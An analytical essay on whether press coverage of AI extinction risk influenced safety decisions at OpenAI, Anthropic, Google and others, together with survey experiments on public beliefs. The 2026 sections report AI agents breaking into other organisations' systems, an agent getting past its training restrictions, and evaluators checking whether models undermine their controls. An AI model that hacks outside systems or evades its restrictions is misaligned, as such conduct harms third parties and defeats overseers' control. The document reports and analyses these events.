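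OpenAI's new alignment team appeared 36 days after the extinction statement, so press coverage could have influenced its creation. But most of the team and its research plan predated the coverage. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023), OpenAI's earlier alignment team was already working on training AI systems to do alignment research, and most of its members joined the new team. OpenAI had published that plan in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. It finished training GPT-4 the same month, so its managers knew what the model could do long before any reporter did. In February 2023, a month before the pause letter, Altman wrote that OpenAI would proceed as if the risks were "existential".

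Superalignment's new elements were the deadline, the computing pledge, the public language about extinction, and the appointment of Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, as co-leader with Jan Leike. If coverage influenced Superalignment, it probably influenced these elements. OpenAI gave a purely technical reason for the team and didn't mention the letter or the statement, but a company has little reason to credit its critics. OpenAI also used the announcement to recruit, telling machine learning experts that this was their "time to make the switch". A large computing pledge appeals to such people, and more of them were probably willing to switch after months of headlines about extinction.

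Other companies reacted differently to the same headlines. Meta signed the White House commitments but set up no comparable team in 2023. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, called existential risk "complete B.S.", and its president of global affairs compared the discussion to a "moral panic". In November, about two weeks after Britain's AI safety summit, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the staff to its generative AI products. Attention seems to have produced safety teams mainly where leaders already believed in the danger, though such belief didn't always lead to a team. Musk signed the pause letter, but less than four months later he launched xAI, a new competitor, without announcing a team like Superalignment. The comparison between Meta and OpenAI is only suggestive, because Meta was also a less obvious target.

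Government pressure explains the Frontier Model Forum more than the press does. The companies had promised the White House that they would establish or join a forum on safety standards, and four of them announced one five days later. Cooperation on safety had also begun before that promise. *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (Kahn, 2023) described a paper of 25 May in which researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several non-profits proposed common tests for extreme risks. Google was already asking for protection under antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety with each other. A paper with that many authors takes months to write, so work on it must have begun before the May statement.

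The Preparedness team has the clearest link to a political date, since OpenAI announced it six days before the British summit. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* mentions the summit and the July commitments, and the company announced the team again in an update written for the summit. Aleksander Madry, who led the team, gave another reason for creating it in his *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023) to a Senate forum in December, saying that AI development was speeding up across the industry.

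Three days later, he gave a talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (Madry, 2023), explaining what the team added. The existing Safety Systems team dealt with misuse of OpenAI's current products, and Superalignment dealt with AI that might act against people. His team would measure and forecast how much harm people could do with more powerful models. He joked that academics start a committee to solve a problem while companies start a team, and that a team's branding is very important. The team's initial subjects were persuasion, cyberattacks, models that act or copy themselves without human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The May paper had covered largely the same subjects, so OpenAI did not invent this agenda for the summit, though the summit may have determined the timing.

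Press coverage could still have influenced companies through governments. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023, and his office listed "existential threats" among the subjects they discussed. He announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement. The same three executives had signed that statement, which made the news. If the coverage led the government to put pressure on the companies, their own leaders had started the process, so outside pressure and the leaders' own initiative can't be separated as explanations for a company's decision here.

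### Twenty per cent of the computing power

The computing pledge would have been among the most expensive responses of the year if OpenAI had kept it. Leike said at the time that 20% was "not a small amount". But the promise was vaguer than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by June 2023, and the company's supply was growing fast. If that supply grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be only 2% of it. OpenAI also dedicated the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have argued that the new team was never meant to receive it all.

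*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team never received anything close to 20%, according to six people who knew its work. Managers gave the team a small regular budget that they reassessed every quarter, and they routinely refused its requests for more chips. One of the six said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or almost nothing for three years and most of it in the fourth. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. The six spoke anonymously, and some feared for their jobs or shares, but Leike made the same complaint publicly.

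The timing gives little support to the idea that OpenAI denied the team chips because the public had lost interest. Five sources said the shortages got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried to remove Altman and failed. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortages went back to the team's beginning, which would mean July 2023, just after the extinction statement and before the British summit. Both accounts put the cause inside the company. However, nobody has published monthly counts of extinction coverage for this period, so managers may also have felt safer refusing the team's requests as coverage declined.

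OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike left the same week. On 17 May Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That day Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold its work into wider research. About 25 people moved to other teams. The team had lasted ten months of its planned four years. Downs expected organisations produced by public attention to outlast it, but this one may have done so only briefly, if at all.

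Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on rigorous tests of models under development than on theories about future ones. The law professor Peter Salib rejected this kind of explanation in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024). He wrote that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work for anyone worried about AI risk, so its safety experts would leave only if the company had clearly abandoned safety.

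Salib infers OpenAI's motives too quickly from the departures. A company can take a risk seriously and still think that a separate team is the wrong way to handle it, and OpenAI's Preparedness team continued. But managers had refused the closed team's requests for chips while it still existed. That counts more heavily against OpenAI than the closure does, because a change of method doesn't explain it.

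### What bad publicity won in 2024

The closure prompted press coverage, which then led to changes at OpenAI, most quickly to the agreements that departing employees had to sign. Vox reported that OpenAI could cancel the shares of anyone who criticised it after leaving. Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed", that he hadn't known of the clause, and that the company had never enforced it. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it.

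This is the best case for press influence in the period. After one article, the company responded publicly, addressed exactly what the article described, and gave up a way of silencing critics. But Altman said the company was already changing its exit paperwork.

On 28 May, 11 days after Leike's thread, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee of its board. The committee had four members, including Altman, and 90 days to review the company's safety practices. OpenAI said in the same announcement that it had begun training its next major model, which gave it another reason to set up a committee then. Doing so required little of OpenAI, and the committee could not reassure many critics while the chief executive was reviewing his own company. In September OpenAI removed Altman from the committee, appointed the computer scientist Zico Kolter to chair it, and gave it the power to delay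 a model's release. This was a larger concession, at least on paper, and it came after a summer of further criticism.

In July, prompted by press coverage, five senators wrote to Altman and asked, among other things, whether OpenAI would honour its computing pledge. Altman answered on X that the company was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". This was easier to keep than the original promise, which concerned superintelligence, because it could include filters for a chatbot already on sale.

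Google DeepMind drew much less criticism that spring, which makes it a useful comparison. In February 2024 it combined its safety teams into one organisation under Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, and added a team for risks from artificial general intelligence. Its bad press at the time concerned mistakes by its Gemini models. The day after the reorganisation became public, Google suspended Gemini's ability to create pictures of people. A reorganisation of that size takes more than a week to plan, so the row over the pictures can hardly have caused it. No wave of extinction warnings had preceded it either.

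Google DeepMind also published its first safety framework on 17 May, the day of Leike's thread. The thread probably did not prompt it, since the company must have been writing the framework for months. An AI summit also opened in Seoul four days later, where governments secured promises from 16 companies to publish such documents.

### Closures after 2024's wave of criticism

Safety researchers kept leaving OpenAI despite the critical coverage. Fortune (2024) listed eight more who had left by late August, including John Schulman, one of the founders. In July OpenAI had moved Madry from Preparedness to work on reasoning models, but the team survived, probably partly because it assessed how dangerous each new model was as part of every product launch. Superalignment worked on models that didn't exist yet, so closing it didn't delay any upcoming product.

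In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very powerful AI. Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, testified at the Musk trial that staff could look for other jobs in the company, but that she saw none where she could do the work she cared about. According to Piedmont Exedra's account of her testimony, she learned at the end of 2024 that Superalignment would also be disbanded. This conflicts with news reports from May 2024, which are more reliable on this point because reporters wrote them the same week. The closure of AGI Readiness drew much less coverage than Superalignment's, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have made any new promise in response.

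By then companies had less political reason to talk about extinction. Altman had urged senators in 2023 to license powerful AI, but in 2025 he told them that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership. The Future of Life Institute contrasts his earlier warning of "lights out for all of us" with a 2025 essay in which he expected the arrival of superintelligence to feel "manageable". At the Paris summit in February 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the biggest risk could be missing out. Governments' loss of interest may have mattered more to the companies than reporters' did, because governments had arranged the summits and commitments that set deadlines for the 2023 announcements.

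In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded another small group, Mission Alignment, and made its leader "chief futurist". It described the move as routine reorganisation. AI safety was getting public attention at the time. On 9 February Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, had resigned, writing in a letter that "the world is in peril", and newspapers in several countries had reported it.

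Anthropic made the more important change on 24 February, when a rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company said in effect that a careful developer who stopped alone would leave the field to less careful ones. It replaced the pledge with regular reports on risk and published plans for improving its safeguards.

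The press was watching Anthropic closely that month because of its dispute with the American government over military use of its models, so a lack of attention does not explain well why the company dropped its pledge to pause. Competition explains the decision better, and so does the prospect of having to keep the promise. Managers who thought that a model dangerous enough to trigger a pause was far off would have had little reason to remove the pledge. Critics objected at once, but Anthropic did not restore it in the following months.

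The last column of the table rates the evidence that press coverage influenced each decision, either directly or through governments.

| Decision | Date | Preceding coverage | Stated reason | Cost | Case for press influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind ethics board | January 2014 | Very little | Condition of the sale to Google | Low, since Google kept it secret | Very weak |
| OpenAI founded | December 2015 | Warnings by Hawking and by Musk himself | AI that benefits everyone; privately, an alternative to Google | $1 billion pledged, little of it for early use | Weak |
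| Anthropic founded | 2021 | Very little on extinction | Safety work on ever larger models | High for the founders | Very weak |
| Superalignment team | 5 July 2023 | Pause letter, extinction statement | Existing methods will fail on superintelligence | 20% of computing power pledged, far less delivered | Moderate for the pledge and the wording, weak for the research |
| Frontier Model Forum | 26 July 2023 | As above | Shared safety standards | Low | Moderate, through governments |
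| Preparedness team | 26 October 2023 | As above, and the approaching summit | Catastrophic misuse, faster progress | Moderate, mostly salaries | Moderate for the date, through governments |
| Google DeepMind reorganisation | February 2024 | Gemini's mistakes | To bring safety work together | Moderate | Weak |
| Superalignment closed | 17 May 2024 | Its leaders' departures | Safety work spread across research | None; it freed staff and chips | Very weak, since most of the coverage followed |
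| Exit agreements changed | May 2024 | Vox report | The clause should not have existed | Loss of a hold over critics | Strong |
| OpenAI board safety committee | 28 May 2024 | Leike's criticism, reports of the broken pledge | Advice on safety decisions | Low at first, higher from September | Fairly strong for the date |
| AGI Readiness closed | October 2024 | Earlier departures | Work moved to other teams | None | Very weak |
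| Anthropic's pause pledge removed | 24 February 2026 | Dispute with the government, Sharma's resignation | A lone pause would not make the world safer | None; it removed a possible future cost | Very weak |

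## What companies did before and after the coverage of September 2026

Before Jacob Coxon's thread appeared on 8 September 2026, OpenAI had already paused some of its training, and Anthropic had already moved about 150 engineers to security and related work. Those decisions followed a series of security incidents, and further faults in OpenAI's models explain much of what it did later in September. The coverage probably had more influence on the public pledges that followed the thread, especially on their timing. This comparison is limited because the press also covered the summer's incidents, so a decision made in August came before the wave of extinction warnings but after some press attention.

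| Date in 2026 | Decision | Stated reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic halts external tests of its models' hacking ability | Better security and alignment | Less knowledge of its models, little revenue |
| 18 August (announced) | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks' progress on its latest models |
| 31 August | Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Better security and alignment | The products they would have built |
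| 12 September | Anthropic promises outside evaluators access like an employee's; OpenAI matches it | Faster AI progress and the Hugging Face attack | Staff time and some secrecy, but only once evaluators arrive |
| 12 September (published) | OpenAI puts off its share sale | Too much safety work to do | Later access to investors' money |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses training and other work on its most capable models | An agent got past its restrictions | Progress on its main products |
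| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour by the model | Revenue from a release planned for October |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Public confidence in AI systems | Low, since the accord is voluntary |
| 30 November (announced) | Anthropic delays its next model by at least six weeks | Better security and alignment; no incident | Part of its lead over rivals |
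| 30 November (announced) | Anthropic transfers more than 100 staff to safety work | As above | Their work on more capable models |
| 30 November | OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence | People must keep control | None until it applies them |

### The incidents of the summer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed during the summer that one of their AI models had broken into another organisation's computer systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the dates: 21 July for OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, 30 July for three break-ins by Anthropic's Claude, and 5 August for one by Meta's Muse. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs.

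Anthropic halted the external tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure and a week before its own disclosure. The press had no Anthropic incident to report yet, so bad publicity about the company is very unlikely to have prompted the halt. Anthropic's managers may already have found the problem, or OpenAI's news may have led them to look for one.

OpenAI gave up more in its August pause. It stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on models it was preparing for release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. That was 11 days before Coxon posted, so the later coverage cannot have caused the pause.

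The transfer of 150 product engineers is the strongest sign that Anthropic was changing its priorities before the September coverage. A company can halt a test in an afternoon, but a transfer this large takes longer because the company has to choose the people, find them new managers and give up the features they were building. Anthropic had presumably begun planning the move by mid-August.

### Four days after the thread

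On Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, even if its rivals did not. They would check that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei also proposed that companies in democracies coordinate their pace and that governments seek agreement with China, but Anthropic could carry out neither proposal alone.

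Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown a swarm of agents going after targets nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not cite the coverage as a reason, though he had little motive to credit it.

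Parts of the plan were older than the thread. According to The Decoder, Amodei had already asked in a June essay for mandatory tests by qualified outsiders and for a government agency that could block dangerous models. Anthropic had also spent the past year working with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, on reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, wrote on 29 September in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that it had been taking steps towards this kind of work for "the last couple of months", or since about late July.

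Between June and September, Anthropic became willing to act alone. According to Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, Anthropic's June pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. Its September promise about evaluators had no such condition. Both the summer's incidents and the September wave of coverage came between the two pledges, so the dates can't separate their effects. Amodei could have drafted the essay in August or written most of it in the four days after Coxon's thread and Evan Hubinger's reply. Most likely, the coverage influenced when the essay came out and perhaps made Amodei willing to commit Anthropic alone, while the idea of outside scrutiny came from earlier work.

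Amodei published the essay at 10 am Eastern time. Elon Musk endorsed it an hour later, Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 pm, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called its direction correct at 7 pm (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The same day, Altman called the plan for evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would follow it. He can't have negotiated any terms by then, which may help to explain why OpenAI later offered less.

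Altman also said that pacing had been a main subject of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If so, the discussions probably began before Coxon's thread, perhaps during the August pause. The claim is convenient for Altman, because it makes OpenAI look like more than a follower, but a decision he announced that weekend gives it some support. In an interview on the Friday, before Amodei's essay appeared, he told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. The decision meant waiting longer for a very large amount of money. Altman disclosed it three days after the thread, but companies rarely drop plans for a share sale that quickly, so OpenAI had probably been considering it before then.

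### OpenAI's second pause and the White House accord

OpenAI stopped work twice more before the end of the month. By 25 September it had paused training, testing and other work that involved outside tools on its most capable models, after an agent got past its restrictions during training. Three days later, news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company wanted to weigh the model's capabilities against its unauthorised behaviour.

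Although the coverage was heavy at the time, companies made each decision because of a specific fault. OpenAI had already paused training over a fault in August, when few people outside the field were talking about extinction. The coverage may still have made it harder to continue despite a fault, because releasing a model that had broken its limits in tests would have been a bigger risk with customers and lawmakers in late September than in June.

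On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a single page of voluntary promises, which Trump called corporate "self-policing". Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

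The accord addresses the incidents more closely than the extinction warnings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifically asks companies to ensure their models do not hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways. It names cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but it sets no limit on how capable a model may become, which was Coxon's worry. It also appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, so each company can choose who checks its work and how. The government, too, had moved in this direction before the wave of coverage. In June, Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining advanced models before their release.

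Public alarm probably affected the accord's timing. Trump had called fears of extinction a hoax, but the midterm elections were weeks away and members of Congress were demanding action. A voluntary accord let him respond without supporting a law. It also helped the companies, some of which had spent the previous two weeks saying publicly that they should slow down.

### The announcements of 30 November

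*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, set out five principles for a federal law and described steps Anthropic had already taken towards them. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. Amodei still thought stopping AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable".

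The step that made headlines was Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had decided the next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it could yet provide. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. He will extend it if he isn't satisfied by January.

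If his statement is true, a new accident was not the trigger, but the summer's incidents may still have mattered. In September he had written that every company should act as though the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. A company that took this seriously would delay a new model without waiting for its own accident.

Anthropic had also made the decision well before the essay. According to Tech Trenches, the company disclosed in its prospectus of 26 October that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect it better against theft, so nothing that happened in November can have caused that decision. "Recently" is too vague to show whether Anthropic decided before or after 8 September, and a dated internal plan would be better evidence than either public account. The prospectus gives only theft as the reason, while the essay adds alignment,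 which fits better with Amodei's campaign for a law.

The six weeks set Anthropic back, but it is hard to measure how much. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking account of the essay, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he acknowledged that smaller research projects had continued, which will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic also went on selling new products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It announced a hold on the general release of new frontier models only at the end of November, to last until it gets better at spotting misuse.

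Dozens of Anthropic engineers who had worked on making models more capable had already joined teams for alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others were in the process of moving, according to UA.News. These transfers appear to be separate from the August one, which involved product engineers. Anthropic also says that it has fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own software and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. If these figures are right, the company has made a sustained effort since the summer, which the September coverage alone would not explain because the effort began earlier.

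Anthropic also adopted a rule that when it trains a model more advanced than any before, nobody may use that model for research on making future models more capable, except safety research, for the first 14 days. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A two-week wait is a small burden for a company, and as Tech Trenches objects, Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work.

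A few hours after the essay, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies limit how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and raise the limit as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that it had dealt with the dangers of one level before it moved to the next. The first check would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. OpenAI suggested measuring how advanced a model is by its perplexity, a score for how well it predicts the next piece of a text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their scores are hard to compare. OpenAI did not explain what part governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

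OpenAI had at least part of its proposal ready before Amodei's essay appeared. Writing on 28 November, two days before the essay, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company had already released data on its models' perplexity over time. Amodei's announcement may have determined which day OpenAI published the proposal.

OpenAI also reportedly shifted 5 to 10% of its computing power, which could be the most expensive safety decision of the autumn. The figure is unconfirmed. Like the company's 2023 promise of 20%, it means little without knowing the date, the total computing power and who receives the share.

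### Five other explanations

The incidents explain more of what the companies did than any other factor. They came before the costly decisions of the summer, and the companies addressed the faults by pausing training, restricting tests and adding security engineers. The incidents explain the public pledges less well. Amodei promised to admit evaluators four days after the thread, when he had known about the Hugging Face attack for more than seven weeks. The attack gave him a reason to make the promise, but he could have made it in August.

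Employees were also pressing their companies before the wave of coverage. Staff at AI companies wrote a letter in July, about two months before Coxon resigned. At OpenAI, researchers' concerns seem to have directly influenced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. However, reporting that a model breaks its limits is part of a researcher's job as well as a form of pressure, so the case also supports the explanation that companies were responding to incidents. After 8 September, staff pressure can no longer be separated from the coverage, because insiders had started the wave.

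Official investigations and the threat of new laws probably mattered most in the autumn. Berkowitz wrote on 13 September that members of Congress were pleading with the Speaker of the House to keep it in session to deal with AI. He suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Coxon's thread had helped to create this demand, so the political pressure was partly a result of the coverage and not an entirely separate influence on companies.

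California sued OpenAI in November, the same week the company announced its outside evaluators. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* presents the evaluators as a response to political pressure. The lawsuit itself can't have prompted the four contracts, because they would have taken more than a few days to negotiate, but OpenAI may have known for months that the state was investigating.

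Competition would normally discourage a company from delaying a model. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025, according to KTVU. At that speed, a rival that keeps training for six weeks could gain more than it would have a year earlier. But competition also helps explain why the companies copy each other's promises so fast. OpenAI answered both of Amodei's essays within hours, and a company that stayed silent might have looked careless to recruits and customers. Competition also limits how much any company will slow down. Amodei wrote in September that American companies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

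Critics' favourite explanation for the September essay is that it was marketing for Anthropic's share sale of 19 November, which raised about $81 billion, the most in history. Alberto mentions this view in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Anthropic listed the delay among the risks in its prospectus and publicised it only after investors had bought their shares, which would be an odd way to attract them. American law restricts what a company may say to promote itself around a share sale, so Anthropic's silence before 19 November doesn't prove that it chose not to promote the delay.

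The dates of the product releases fit the critics' suspicions better. New models came out ten days before the sale, and the hold on general releases became public eleven days after it. The sale may have influenced which work Anthropic delayed and when it told the public, but it is a poor explanation for moving 150 engineers in August. OpenAI's behaviour counts against extending the theory to other companies, since Altman put off a share sale and gave safety as the reason.

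### Google, Meta and Nvidia

Google and Meta did not both respond as Anthropic and OpenAI did, which suggests that heavy coverage of extinction is not enough to make a company slow down. Both had had incidents of their own, and both signed the accord. But Hassabis supported Amodei's essay, while Berkowitz does not list Mark Zuckerberg among its supporters. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Zuckerberg spoke at the White House about several layers of audits and controls and the public's need for confidence that the technology works as intended.

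Google made its clearest response to the press on 18 September, when a question from *The Wall Street Journal* led it to disclose that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May. No change in training is known to have followed. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. Anthropic was also releasing new models in those weeks.

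The comparison is imperfect because the coverage focused on some companies more than others. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic by name. OpenAI was responsible for the worst incident. The resignation and the Hubinger reply both involved Anthropic, which also had a share sale to protect. Companies also sometimes hold back a model without announcing it, so a quiet company may have done more than outsiders know. Still, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had said for years that AI might end humanity, and Zuckerberg had not. In 2023, too, the companies with new safety teams were those whose leaders had spoken of this risk.

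We can learn very little from Nvidia. It mainly sells the chips on which other companies train their models, so it would lose sales if they all slowed down, and it has much less to slow down itself. Signing the accord was an easy way for it to appear responsible. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed alongside the heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, with Brockman signing for OpenAI.

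### What they had carried out by early December

Anthropic began to keep its promise about evaluators within five weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, said that a team from METR had started work with access like an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish their findings without the company's approval, subject to limited cuts to protect such things as customer data and some details of how the models work. Anthropic was also working with the consultancy Accenture and SecureBio, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

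OpenAI took two months and offered less. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether its models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI says the assessors will see some of the material its own researchers see, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models.

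OpenAI places considerable restrictions on its outside assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect security or intellectual property, and that it chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that METR's work at the company would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral judge, but these points come from the companies' own announcements. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

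Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good partners and deserves some credit for inviting them voluntarily. But he noticed that the company linked the programme to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. The accord asks only for an outside auditor or evaluator, which is much easier to provide than access like an employee's. OpenAI may have been replacing a promise it made at the height of the coverage with a weaker one two and a half weeks later.

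Even the weaker version goes beyond what OpenAI allowed in the summer. When METR staff and another researcher investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site in total and relied heavily on AI to read the material. Apollo also won the right to tell the public about the limits on its work, so if OpenAI refuses to show it something important, outsiders may at least find out.

In early December, the promises of 30 November were only days old. OpenAI had published perplexity data but had not yet applied a limit to any model. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days requires an act of Congress. Anthropic's delay will last until at least January. METR's six evaluators could then compare the date when pretraining starts with the company's original plan, if Anthropic shows it to them. Other outsiders can't make that comparison.

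## What coverage does to public beliefs about AI risk

People who have just read headlines about an AI catastrophe rate AI as somewhat more capable of causing one. In three large experiments, they did not consistently become less worried about harms AI already causes. Polls show little sign that the September 2026 coverage made belief in the danger more common. In early October, 62% of American voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025. Several polls that September had more alarming results, but their questions were different. In June, even among voters who expected extinction, most did not count AI among their top two issues.

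### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction hypothesis in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

The researchers assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the three sets would differ only in topic.

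The first study took place on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study. Depending on the study, participants rated how capable AI was of causing a harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines. The P-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of the P-values would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi also calculated stricter, adjusted P-values.

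| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
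| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. That is a modest effect, given that people had read the headlines only minutes earlier. Six of the seven ratings of immediate harm also rose, although they should have fallen if the distraction hypothesis were right. Only the first of these increases is clearly more than chance.

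The exception is the 0.42-point fall in the second study, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms lower. The fall narrowly missed the threshold, and anyone who believes that talk of catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms could fairly cite it. But the third study was larger and found a slight rise on the same scale. A rough calculation from its unadjusted P-value puts the true effect between −0.2 and +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the second study's. However, half the participants in the second study were British, and each participant rated only one statement of each kind, whereas those in the third rated them all.

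In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the two about equally for impact, which is odd because the end of humanity would seem to have more impact than any other harm. Some participants may have rated the impact of a catastrophe lower because they doubted it would happen.

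Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is more cautious than their paper's title. Hoes was also cautious in the University of Zurich's press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

### What five headlines cannot show

By February 2024 there had been a year of news about the pause letter, the extinction statement and ChatGPT, and the control group had surely seen some of it. The experiments therefore measured what five more headlines added to that coverage. Someone who had never heard an extinction warning might react more strongly. The experiments also don't show what happens over months. Repeated coverage could strengthen the effect, or it could bore people, as Downs would expect.

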